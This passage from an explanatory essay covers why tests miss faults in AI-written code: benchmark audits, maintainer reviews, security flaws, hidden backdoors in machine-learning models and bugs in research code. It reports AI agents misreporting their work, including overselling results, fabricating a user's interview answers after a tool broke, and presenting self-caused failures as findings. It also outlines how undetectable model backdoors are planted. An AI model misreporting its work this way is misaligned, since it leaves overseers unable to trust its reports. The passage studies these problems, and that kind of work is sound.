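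OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The audit also counted tasks whose tests check too little and accept an incomplete fix. Engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, and AI agents supervised by humans found it in 4.1%. Both figures are probably too low, because the reviewers examined only tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong fixes that passed.

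### What maintainers would merge

A more direct way to find bad fixes among those that pass the tests is to ask the project's maintainers. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study in which four maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 AI fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The fixes addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified and came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged long before, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

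The maintainers worked on GitHub much as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the tests. METR told them the fixes had passed. It also asked them to overlook the lack of new tests in a pull request, which made the AI's fixes easier to accept.

The maintainers would have merged between about a third and a half of the AI fixes that passed, depending on the model, and 68% of the human fixes. To adjust for the human fixes the maintainers rejected, METR divides each model's score by 68%, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. Even with that adjustment, the maintainers rejected roughly half of the passing AI fixes, and the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

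The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict reviewer may account for part of the pytest gap.

The maintainers also looked at 31 AI fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid fix for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI had picked out the tasks that a strong model kept failing, and 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate of 15%.

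Larger changes may fare worse. In a smaller, earlier study, METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks. The human solutions to these tasks changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with 17 in the later study. The model passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read some of its pull requests and judged that none of those could be merged as they stood.

### Would a better test have caught the fault?

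The maintainers in the 2026 study gave a main reason for each rejection. Some fixes did not solve the issue or had bugs of their own, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written.

A better test can catch the first kind of fault, because running the program on the right input reveals it, but choosing that input is difficult. As OpenAI points out, the tests in a pull request are written to check one particular fix, so they cover the places where that fix might go wrong. A model may solve the problem differently and make a mistake in a place those tests don't cover.

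It is easy to write a test for the SymPy function that doesn't depend on the fix. With a divisor of 17, x has only 17 possible values, so a few lines of code can try them all and list every solution. A computer can quickly check all 27,000 equations in which the power, the target and the divisor each run from 1 to 30. This would have exposed the missing zero without a bug report. Django's login function can't be tested this way, because what it should do depends on how thousands of websites use it.

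Regression tests are meant to catch damage to other code, but the fixes that METR's maintainers rejected for causing such damage had passed all the regression tests in SWE-bench. The damage was in places those tests didn't cover, such as email login in a project that tests only usernames. Maintainers notice such damage because they remember who uses a function and how. A project can get some of the same protection by running the test suites of public programs that depend on it, but it can't do this for private ones.

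Faults in the writing are different, because the program may behave perfectly. Another Django task concerns the pattern that decides which usernames are allowed:

```
^[\w.@+-]+$      before
^[\w.@+-]+\Z     after
```

The part in square brackets lists the permitted characters. In Python, `$` matches the end of the text but also just before a final line break, so Django accepted "maria" followed by a line break. `\Z` matches only the very end. Django had two such patterns, one for plain English letters and one for all alphabets, and the human fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in both.

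Suppose a model left both patterns unchanged and gave each one a separate ten-line function that rejects usernames ending in a line break. Django would then accept exactly the same usernames as with the human fix, so no test of usernames could distinguish the two fixes. A maintainer would still object because the code is needlessly long and anyone who copies the pattern without the function will copy the bug.

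Automatic tools called linters find some faults of this sort, such as untidy layout or unused variables. METR's maintainers had no linter. In ordinary work, a model could have run one and fixed some of the faults they complained about before anyone read the code. A linter can't judge whether a repair is in the right place, but an AI reviewer might be able to by reading the code.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more fixes that passed without solving the issue. The maintainers accepted hardly any more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than before, though many more failed only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Claude models of its time.

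### Human fixes and newer models

The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human fixes, although their own projects had merged all of them. Some of these rejections reflect taste, and on average they rated the human fixes as 90% of the way to something they would merge. The 68% acceptance rate comes from only 47 fixes, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

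Taste doesn't explain the whole gap, though. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a fix passed if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human fixes met this standard, but the AI models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

A fairer complaint is that the AI had only one attempt, while the human fixes were finished work. Most developers revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks better instructions and some feedback would fix many of the faults, and does not claim that the models were incapable of writing code maintainers would accept. But maintainers have to read the code to give feedback, so this is a better defense of the models than of relying on tests instead of reading the code.

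Models have also improved since Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities of public models were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's data don't clearly show whether the gap between tests and maintainers closes as models improve. Scores from the tests rose about 10 points a year faster than scores from maintainers, but most of that difference disappears if one counts only models that were the best of their time.

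Newer models still often fail on unfamiliar code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks from companies' private code, which no model can have memorised from the internet. The top model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, while the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%. However, ten tasks is a very small sample, and they may be harder than the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro.

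The research group Epoch AI has compared recent models with the standard it expects of its own employees. Few of its tasks resemble bug fixes, but people judged the results, as METR's maintainers did. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to building interactive data tools. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get and had one attempt at each task, without help.

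*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one small experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

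*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard on any task.

Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, so "none on any task" sounds worse than it is. Before the October results, it dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

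## Security: faults that ordinary tests do not look for

A feature has to work on the inputs people are likely to give it, but a security check also has to work on inputs an attacker chose because they might get past it.

Suppose a shop's gift cards have nine-digit codes, and a fault makes its program accept 000000000 as a card worth £500. The program gets only this one of the billion possible codes wrong. That would be an excellent record for an ordinary feature, because a shop with 200,000 orders a year and random inputs would meet the fault about once in 5,000 years. A million random tests would have a 0.1% chance of finding it. But an attacker would probably try 000000000 in the first minute, and could then use it every day.

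One test with nine zeros would have caught this fault, but somebody has to think of that test, and some attacks are much harder to think of. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes one against html-sanitizer, a Python library that removes dangerous markup from text before a website displays it. For example, it removes `<script>`, which starts a program in the reader's browser. The library removed the markup and then converted unusual characters, including the wide versions of `<` and `>` that some East Asian keyboards produce, to ordinary ones. An attacker could type `＜script＞` in wide characters, which the library would leave in place as harmless text and then convert into working markup. The repair was to convert the characters first.

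### A user's text in a header

Before a web page, a server sends headers, which are lines of information for the browser. Suppose one of them contains the name of a file that a user uploaded. If the user puts a line break in the name, followed by text that looks like another header, the browser receives this:

```
X-File-Name: report.pdf
Set-Cookie: session=1234
```

The second line stores a cookie chosen by the attacker in the browser of anyone who opens the page. This attack is called header injection.

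Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs and almost good code* describes a 24-line function that a leading AI model wrote to prevent it. The function deletes line breaks and other control characters, replaces slashes with underscores, and turns everything except letters, digits and a few symbols into codes that start with a percent sign. The file name above becomes `report.pdfSet-Cookie%3A%20session%3D1234`, which is ugly but stays on one line.

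The programmer accepted the code after confirming that the idea was right and that the tests covered the edge cases. Then an automatic check failed because no test ran one small part of the function, which added a zero to one-digit codes so that a line break would become `%0A` instead of `%A`. No test could run this part, because only control characters have one-digit codes and the function had already deleted them. The programmer replaced the function with one that used a library routine and was 15 lines shorter. The AI's version had been safe, and even slightly more precise about which symbols to encode, but needlessly complicated.

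Someone who reads the function can also see that it treats each character separately. Testing all 1.1 million or so Unicode characters, one at a time, could therefore prove that no text of any length produces a line break. Without reading the code, a tester couldn't rule out that a particular pair of characters would produce one.

Most AI-written code does worse here. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, had 32 models write short functions, including one that sets a header. Nearly all the working versions of that function let line breaks through. Typically, the code checked the value's type and then copied the value into the header unchanged. Only OpenAI's models did noticeably better. More than half of GPT-5's working versions kept line breaks out, but its successor lost part of that gain.

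### Leaks that no single run reveals

This function checks a password correctly for every possible guess:

```
def matches(guess, password):
    if len(guess) != len(password):
        return False
    for g, p in zip(guess, password):
        if g != p:
            return False      # stop at the first wrong letter
    return True
```

Suppose the password is eight lowercase letters, which allows about 209 billion possibilities. An attacker who can time the function precisely makes 26 guesses, each starting with a different letter. Twenty-five of them fail at the first letter. The other gets as far as the second letter and takes very slightly longer, so the attacker now knows how the password starts. Repeating this for each position takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses. Real timings are noisy, but even if the attacker repeats every guess a thousand times, that is only 208,000 attempts. (Well-run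 websites store a scrambled form of each password, which defeats this particular attack, but programs compare other secrets in the same way.)

The function should compare every letter before it answers. A functional test can't tell the two versions apart, and neither can a single timing. If one check takes three microseconds, that is neither right nor wrong until someone compares it with another. With the guess "maple", the function above makes three comparisons if the password is "mango" and one if it is "river". The requirement is that for any guess g and any two passwords s₁ and s₂ of the same length,

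**time(g, s₁) = time(g, s₂).**

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gave requirements of this kind their name. A program meets an ordinary requirement if each of its runs is acceptable on its own. A hyperproperty applies to the whole set of a program's runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on the others. To find a timing leak, a tester has to compare pairs of runs.

Clarkson and Schneider also give an example of a correct compiler breaking a hyperproperty. A program has a secret that is either 0 or 1, and it may print 0, 1 or the secret. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is, so the output reveals nothing about it. Suppose a compiler makes the program always print the secret. This obeys the rule Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(S), because the source allows the program to print the secret, but the output now reveals the secret.

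Real compilers cause timing leaks when they make code faster. Dankbaar found in *The disappearance of constant time execution* that from version 17 on, LLVM's C compiler Clang could turn source code that older versions had compiled safely into code whose running time varied. One vulnerable routine is part of the default configuration of OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers. Programmers complicate their code to stop compilers from making such changes, but *Fun with flags* (2025) reports that newer compilers can undo most of these complications.

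For a long time the only dependable remedy was to write the sensitive parts in assembly. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (Trail of Bits, 2025) announced an addition to LLVM that lets programmers mark choices that must take constant time. Alexandre was still revising part of it in March (*Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, 2026). People who write cryptographic code therefore still have a good reason to read their compiler's output.

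### Testing the same code for function and security

AI agents introduce timing leaks too. When someone tries to log in to a Django account that has no usable password, Django deliberately does a slow dummy calculation before it refuses. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote this code to refuse immediately. The login still fails, and the agent's version passed the functional tests, but an attacker can learn from the quick refusal that the username exists.

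The example comes from SusVibes, a benchmark introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses 186 features that programmers had written with a security fault and later repaired. The researchers removed each feature and asked agents to write it again, with a general reminder about security but no mention of the fault. They then ran functional tests and separate tests for the fault. A solution had to pass both to count as secure, because a program that does nothing would also be free of the fault.

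The best agent wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of them. About four out of five working solutions were therefore insecure. The benchmark contains only features that a person had already got wrong, so this isn't the rate for ordinary code, and it doesn't show that people do better.

Newer models have improved a lot. Endor Labs, a company that sells security tools, runs them on an extended version of SusVibes. These results come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) and Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*:

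| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Endor Labs gives no credit when an agent seems to have remembered the published fix. This rule lowered Opus 5's security score by 14 points and Fable 5.1's by about 4. The last column has hardly changed since Opus 5, so Fable 5.1 leads mainly because more of its code works. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) finds a similar gap on SusVibes, where the pass rate of every frontier model it tested was 38 to 44 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests.

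Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions, 67 were secure, but the functional tests could not be used to tell which ones. Haynes estimates that paying an engineer to read each of the 156 for half an hour would cost about $7,800, while running the model cost $672. As models get cheaper, reading makes up a larger share of the total cost.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a separate set of 450 tasks in seven languages and attacked the running programs. Six agents wrote working code for between 73.6% and 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was also secure for only 25.1%. The researchers favoured difficult faults, so these figures aren't typical of everyday code either. But "secure" here means only that the code resisted the attacks they tried.

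In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports YAML files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. It had used the YAML reader's default settings, which let an uploaded file make the program create almost any kind of object. Attackers can use this to run their own code.

The agents did best on memory faults, producing working and secure code in 34% of attempts. They managed this in only 0.7% of attempts when the program had to keep certain data from certain people. Careful programmers check that an index is inside a list in any project, but nobody had told the agents who was allowed to see which data. Much of the problem is therefore an incomplete specification. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other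 models gained about 16 points, and a fourth gained only one. The added sentence barely helped when the program had to withhold data, because it didn't tell the agents which data to withhold.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Sometimes the supplier is the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can make a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and the model will approve it.

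"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a supplier can add a backdoor, usable only with a secret key, to any model that sorts inputs into categories. Without the key, no efficient test can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time grows very quickly with the size of the problem, so a tester with unlimited time could still succeed. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

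Testing will not reveal this backdoor, but examining the model's internals might, because the proof does not rule that out. A second theorem rules it out for one particular way of training a simple neural network, assuming that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Under that assumption, no efficient method can detect the backdoor, even with the complete model and its training data. Nobody has proved this for the large models that companies use today.

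Both theorems are about machine-learning models, but ordinary programs can also contain a secret trigger, as Thompson's compiler did. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a defender can disable some backdoors without detecting them. Under certain conditions, averaging a model's answers over slightly altered copies of an input disables any backdoor that relies on small enough changes to the input.

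### Finding faults without a human reader

Human programmers wrote the faulty code in SusVibes, and their projects published it, so any reading of the code before publication was not enough to keep the faults out. Other methods can now find or prevent many such faults.

A well-designed library can make a mistake hard to commit. Websites often give users a signed token that proves they have logged in, and a program that checks the token should accept only one particular signing method. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of working AI-written checks in Go got this wrong, compared with 4% in Python. The difference came from the usual Python library rather than from the models being better at security in Python. That library requires the programmer to name the method before it will read a token, so nearly all the programs did.

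Type systems can do the same for header injection. The function from Entropic Thoughts takes text and returns text, so the compiler can't distinguish a safe value from a raw one, and a programmer can forget to call it. If the function returned a special type, and the code that sends headers accepted only that type, the compiler would reject every program that put raw text in a header. A reader would then need to check only the few lines that create the type.

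Fuzzing, which led to fixes in Bun's parsers, can also find security faults that make a program crash. But a program that shows one customer's address to another does not crash, so a fuzzer can detect the fault only if it has a rule for determining whose address it is.

AI models are also much better at finding faults than you would expect from the code they write. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find and patch security bugs, the best model scored 80.36% in early November. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.31%, about three times its score for writing secure code in the test by Wu and colleagues. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the scores suggest that models do not apply all their security knowledge when someone asks for a feature. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found direct evidence of this in agents' working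 notes, which often mentioned a risk that remained in the finished code. Training can also help. The models in *SecureVibe* (2026) had a smaller gap between function and security on SusVibes than the more powerful GPT-5.6 Sol.

A separate security review by a model therefore makes sense, preferably by a different model from the one that wrote the code. In the test by Wu and colleagues, 44% of the tasks got secure code from at least one of the six agents, a far higher share than any agent achieved alone. The other 56% got none, so a reviewer chosen from the same six might also miss many of the faults in that code.

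An AI reviewer still reads the code. In one SusVibes task, Fable 5.1 had to rebuild the part of Home Assistant, a program for controlling smart homes, that displays the error log. The original version displayed the log correctly but let anyone on the network see it without logging in. Compagna reports that Fable 5.1 was the only tested model that closed this gap. Before changing any code, it read through the web server's code and noticed that files served this way skipped the login check.

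## Research code: when nobody knows the right output

People write research programs to find answers that nobody has yet, so a wrong answer can look as plausible as the right one. If a program predicts that the sea will rise 61 centimetres by 2100, and 7 of those centimetres come from a bug, nobody can detect the bug from the number alone.

### Programs with no oracle

In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if the correct output can be worked out in theory but is too difficult to work out in practice. Some programs are non-testable because they were written to find an answer nobody knew. Others produce too much output for anyone to check. Weyuker also included cases where the tester has misunderstood the task and compares the output with the wrong specification.

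One remedy is differential testing against a pseudo-oracle, a second program that somebody else writes for the same job. Another is to run the program on simple inputs with known answers, although a bug may affect only complicated inputs.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the source of the oracle, which decides whether a test passes. In 317 of them the oracle is a formal specification, and in 245 it comes from something else, such as an older version of the program. Another 76 rely on faults that are obvious in almost any program, such as a crash. Only 56 deal with having no automatic oracle.

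Even a scientist who has an oracle usually can't confirm that its pass/fail results are correct. Barr and colleagues point out that, except in trivial cases, there is no perfect oracle to compare them with.

People also can't simply look at a program's behaviour and pick out what is wrong. A tool called Daikon runs a program many times and infers rules that the program seems to obey, for instance that a total is never negative. Some of these rules are wrong, so a person has to separate them from the right ones. In a study that Barr and colleagues cite, people classified half of the wrong rules as correct.

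### Geoffrey Chang's protein structures

In 2001 Geoffrey Chang and Christopher Roth published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves substances through the membrane of a bacterial cell. Related proteins help bacteria resist antibiotics and tumours resist drugs, so the structure attracted much attention. The structure was wrong because a small program had swapped pairs of numbers.

To find a protein's shape, crystallographers grow a crystal of it, fire X-rays at the crystal and measure the brightness of the resulting spots. They soak heavy atoms, such as mercury, into the crystal, which makes a small difference in brightness between certain paired spots that would otherwise be almost equal. These differences help them work out the shape.

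*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) traces the error to a program that Chang's laboratory used. The program converted the brightnesses of each pair of spots into amplitudes, which are their square roots, but put the two amplitudes in the wrong order. For brightnesses of 10,404 and 10,000, the amplitudes are 102 and 100, a difference of 2. The program would have returned 100 and 102, a difference of −2.

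You might expect this to ruin everything that followed, and usually it would have. But crystallographers next have to locate the heavy atoms, and the measurements fit the true arrangement and its mirror image equally well. The usual solution is to try both and keep the one that gives a readable map of the protein:

| | True arrangement of heavy atoms | Mirror image of it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct signs | Correct map | Nonsense |
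| Flipped signs | Nonsense | Readable map, but mirrored |

With the signs flipped, this sensible check led the researchers to the mirrored map.

The quality statistics did not reveal the error either. Jeffrey flipped the signs of the differences in data from two other proteins and ran standard programs on the altered data. The statistics barely changed, because they depend on the size of the differences, not their sign.

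The one visible clue that a map is mirrored is the direction of its spirals. Proteins are full of spirals that nearly always turn to the right, and in a mirrored map they turn to the left. Jeffrey could see the direction in a map with a resolution of 3.8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), but it was very hard to make out at 4.5 ångströms, the resolution of the 2001 study. Chang's team fitted a normal protein model to the mirrored map, which put essentially every atom in the wrong place.

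Crystallographers check for such mistakes by setting aside some of the measurements, fitting the model to the rest, and calculating how badly it predicts the ones they set aside. This error, called the free R factor, was high for MsbA. Chang and Roth blamed disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the error by 7 percentage points. But the gap between the errors on the fitted and held-out measurements grew from 7 points to 11, a sign that the extra copies were fitting noise. The held-out measurements also weren't fully independent of the fitted ones, because the crystal contained repeated copies of the protein, which put similar measurements in both sets.

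Jeffrey thinks getting this number into the "publishable range" mattered more than carefully comparing the model with the map. People can search for a passing score without an AI.

Some biologists doubted the structure from the start because biochemical experiments on similar proteins pointed to a different shape. "We looked at [the structure] and knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why," Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*. Nobody else had a picture of a whole protein of this kind. In September 2006, Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a sharper structure of a related protein that didn't match. Chang soon traced the mistake to the program. That December, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006) withdrew three papers from *Science* in *Retraction*, and two more retractions followed in other journals. Other scientists had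 cited the five papers 729 times.

Reviewers of the 2001 paper could not have found the fault by reading the program. The paper's methods section named only standard software, as Dima pointed out on a crystallographers' mailing list after the retraction, and according to Jeffrey, the source code was unavailable. Chang had said that the faulty program came from another laboratory, so Dima also asked whether that laboratory had published structures with the same error.

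A very simple test would have been enough, though. Nobody knew the shape of MsbA, but anyone could work out that 10,404 and 10,000 should become 102 and 100, in that order. A program with no oracle often contains steps that have one, and a team can test those separately. Chang didn't think this step needed testing; he told Gawrylewski, "I didn't question it then."

### Checking one output against another

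When no single output can be checked, a tester may still know how two outputs should be related. Metamorphic testing uses such relations as tests. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that computes eˣ, where e is about 2.718. Whatever the number a is,

**eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1.**

Suppose a programmer approximates eˣ with the formula 1 + x + x²/2. The program returns 1.345 for x = 0.3 and 0.745 for x = −0.3. A tester who knows neither correct value can still check their product, which should be 1 because eˣ · e⁻ˣ = 1. The returned values multiply to about 1.002, so the program isn't accurate to three decimal places.

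Checking that eᵃ × e⁻ᵃ = 1 doesn't catch a program that computes 2ˣ by mistake, because 2ᵃ × 2⁻ᵃ is also exactly 1 for every a. The program passes even though it returns 1.231 for 0.3, when the right answer is 1.350. A program that returns 1 for every input also passes. Checking a single known value, such as e¹ ≈ 2.718, would catch both errors.

Chang's program would also have passed a natural test of this kind. If you swap the two brightnesses in a pair, the two amplitudes should also swap. In the faulty program they did, even though they were in the wrong order both times.

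The method also works outside arithmetic. Researchers have tested search engines by checking, in effect, that a search for "cats or dogs" finds at least as many pages as a search for "cats". For programs that involve chance, testers compare statistics from many runs. Thinking of the right relations is hard, and people mostly do it by hand, often by studying the code.

### Experiments written by AI

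AI companies now have agents write and run experiments, including experiments in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, distinguishes crisp tasks, whose results are easy to check, from fuzzy ones, which take judgement to evaluate. A programming contest problem is crisp, but Leike wrote in April 2026 that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste".

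Writing the code for an experiment is a less crisp task than solving a contest problem. A contest problem is crisp because its organisers have supplied a checker. An experiment comes with a plan in English, and somebody has to decide whether the code carries it out. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) nevertheless gives writing such code as an example of a crisp task, while granting that the work contains many judgement calls.

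Suppose the plan is to ask a model 1,000 questions and report its accuracy. The model answers 630 correctly, and 100 of its answers are too garbled to read. If the code counts these as wrong, the accuracy is 63%. If it leaves them out, the accuracy is 70%. Both versions follow the plan, and its author may not have thought about garbled answers until some turned up. A test can enforce either rule, but only after somebody has noticed the choice. (Mathematical results can escape this problem, because Lean can check a proof once people have agreed on the statement.)

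Even an experiment with a single clear score can mislead. Some alignment researchers study whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one's imperfect answers, as it might one day have to learn from people who know less than it does. They measure how much of the gap between the two models the training closes:

**share of gap closed = (score after training − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak model's score)**

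Suppose the weak model scores 60% on a multiple-choice exam, and the strong model would score 90% if it learned from correct answers. An agent compares two training methods, using this code to mark each answer:

```
if correct_letter in answer:
    score += 1
```

This scoring code gives a point whenever the right letter appears anywhere in the answer. Method A's model always answers with one letter, while Method B's sometimes gives more than one, as in "B or C". On 12% of the questions, Method B's model gives more than one letter and includes the right one.

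| Method | Really correct | Score reported | Gap really closed | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% | 72% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 66% | 78% | 20% | 60% |

The agent's tests might check that "B" earns a point when the answer is B, that "C" doesn't, and that the results file has a line for every question. All of them pass, and the team adopts the worse method. Reading the two lines of code would catch the bug, and so would a metamorphic test that checks that adding a second letter to an answer never raises its score.

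### Welcome results and disappointing ones

People tend to look for bugs when a promising method scores badly, but write up the result without checking the code when it scores well.

Suppose a team tries 100 methods, of which 20 work, and a bug reverses the result in one experiment out of ten. Two of the working methods then look like failures and eight of the useless ones look like successes, so the team sees 26 successes and 74 failures. If it rechecks all the failures, it finds the two working methods and ends up with 28 successes, eight of them false. Rechecking the 26 successes instead would take about a third of the work and remove all eight false ones.

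Real teams don't recheck every failure either. If they never expected a method to work, they are likely to accept a bad score, so a bug can also lead them to reject an unfashionable idea that was right. In both cases the results are biased towards what people already believed or hoped.

An agent's report on code it wrote may not help, because the report isn't independent evidence, as Epoch AI's experience with GPT-6 Astra showed.

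The research lab Transluce has measured how often such reports oversell the work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, it had Claude Opus 5 judge thousands of real coding sessions for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence in the session supports. One example is saying that the tests pass when no test has run.

The judge found overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and in 5.7% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work. It rated the overselling as severe in 1.8% and 0.1% of sessions, respectively. Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generated arguments against each severe rating before the rating was final.

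One of the severe cases in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* could easily have happened in a survey or an experiment. An agent had to interview a user about a planned feature, but its tool for asking questions was broken and all sixteen answers came back empty. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The user asked where the answers had come from.

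The 34.7% figure should be interpreted with some care. It includes minor claims and ones that the agent corrected a few messages later. In one borderline case, the agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, but the user could check the link at a glance. Most of the SWE-chat sessions used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the other hand, the researchers found misleading omissions hard to detect, so the judge probably missed some of them.

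The sessions also cover programming of all kinds, so neither figure is specific to research code. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that overselling occurs mostly on large or difficult tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check. Many experiments fit that description, so their rate may well be higher than average.

### Does repeating the experiment help?

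Scientists usually find mistakes by repeating experiments, building on results and noticing when something doesn't fit, rather than by reading each other's code. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues on these grounds that much of alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. It presents conceptual work as harder to evaluate, because people can do little except think about the arguments.

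The Chang case partly supports this, since other scientists found the error without seeing the program. But that took five years, and Chang's own later work didn't help. His team used the same program to determine the structures of two unrelated proteins and got both wrong. The earlier structures also influenced how the team read the later maps. Dawson and Locher found the problem because they had their own data and didn't depend on Chang's program.

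Repeating the work therefore catches a mistake when the second attempt doesn't share it. Suppose three programmers each write the code for an experiment, and each has a 10% chance of making a particular mistake. If their mistakes are independent, all three make it one time in a thousand. But if half of each programmer's risk comes from an ambiguous line in the plan that they all misread the same way, all three make it about one time in twenty, and adding more programmers hardly changes that.

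Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they are likely to misread a plan in the same way. Different models may do better, but they learn from much of the same text. A second version of the scoring code is more independent if a person, or a different company's model, writes it from the plan without seeing the first. In the exam example, the second scorer would give method B 66% where the first gave 78%. Their results would differ only on the hedged answers, and anyone who looked at a few of those answers would see the bug.

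That check takes few resources, but repeating a whole experiment may take many. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to treating all hard-to-verify tasks as one category. Training a large model a second time is expensive, but it produces a result that people can compare with the first. But if a study uses an AI judge to decide which outputs are "misaligned", and the judge applies the wrong definition, a second run with the same judge will repeat the error and appear to confirm the first result.

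The wrong structure of MsbA misled other laboratories for years, but they eventually recovered. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* acknowledges that later research or the behaviour of real systems exposes mistakes in most fields, but warns that a safety assessment may not leave time for this. If flawed experiments make a dangerous AI look safe, its developers may release it before anyone repeats the experiments.

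Reading the code is another fairly independent check, and a team doesn't have to read all of it. An experiment may have thousands of lines for loading files and drawing charts, where many bugs are obvious or harmless. Usually only a few lines select the data and calculate the score, but a bug there can reverse the conclusion without producing an error message.

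## Applications described in English, and teams that stopped reading the code

Developers can compare a port with the old program, or a GPU kernel with PyTorch, but most new software starts as a request in ordinary English, so there is nothing to compare it with. People who call AI the new compiler usually have this kind of software in mind. Alperen Keles traces the idea to a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that "English is the hottest new programming language."

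### A login page in one sentence

Suppose the shop with the refund program asks an AI, "Add a login page so customers can see their past orders." A good model can have a page working within minutes, but along the way it has to decide:

- whether people log in with an email address, a username or a phone number
- how many wrong passwords to allow, and what to do then (if the account locks after five, anyone can lock a customer out by guessing badly five times)
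- whether to say "no account with that address", which helps a customer who mistyped it but also tells a stranger who shops there
- how long a customer stays logged in, perhaps on a library computer
- how long a password-reset link works, and whether using it logs out every other device
- whether "past orders" includes orders that customers placed before they had an account

If each of the six questions has three sensible answers, the request fits 3⁶ = 729 different programs. A real login page involves far more than six decisions.

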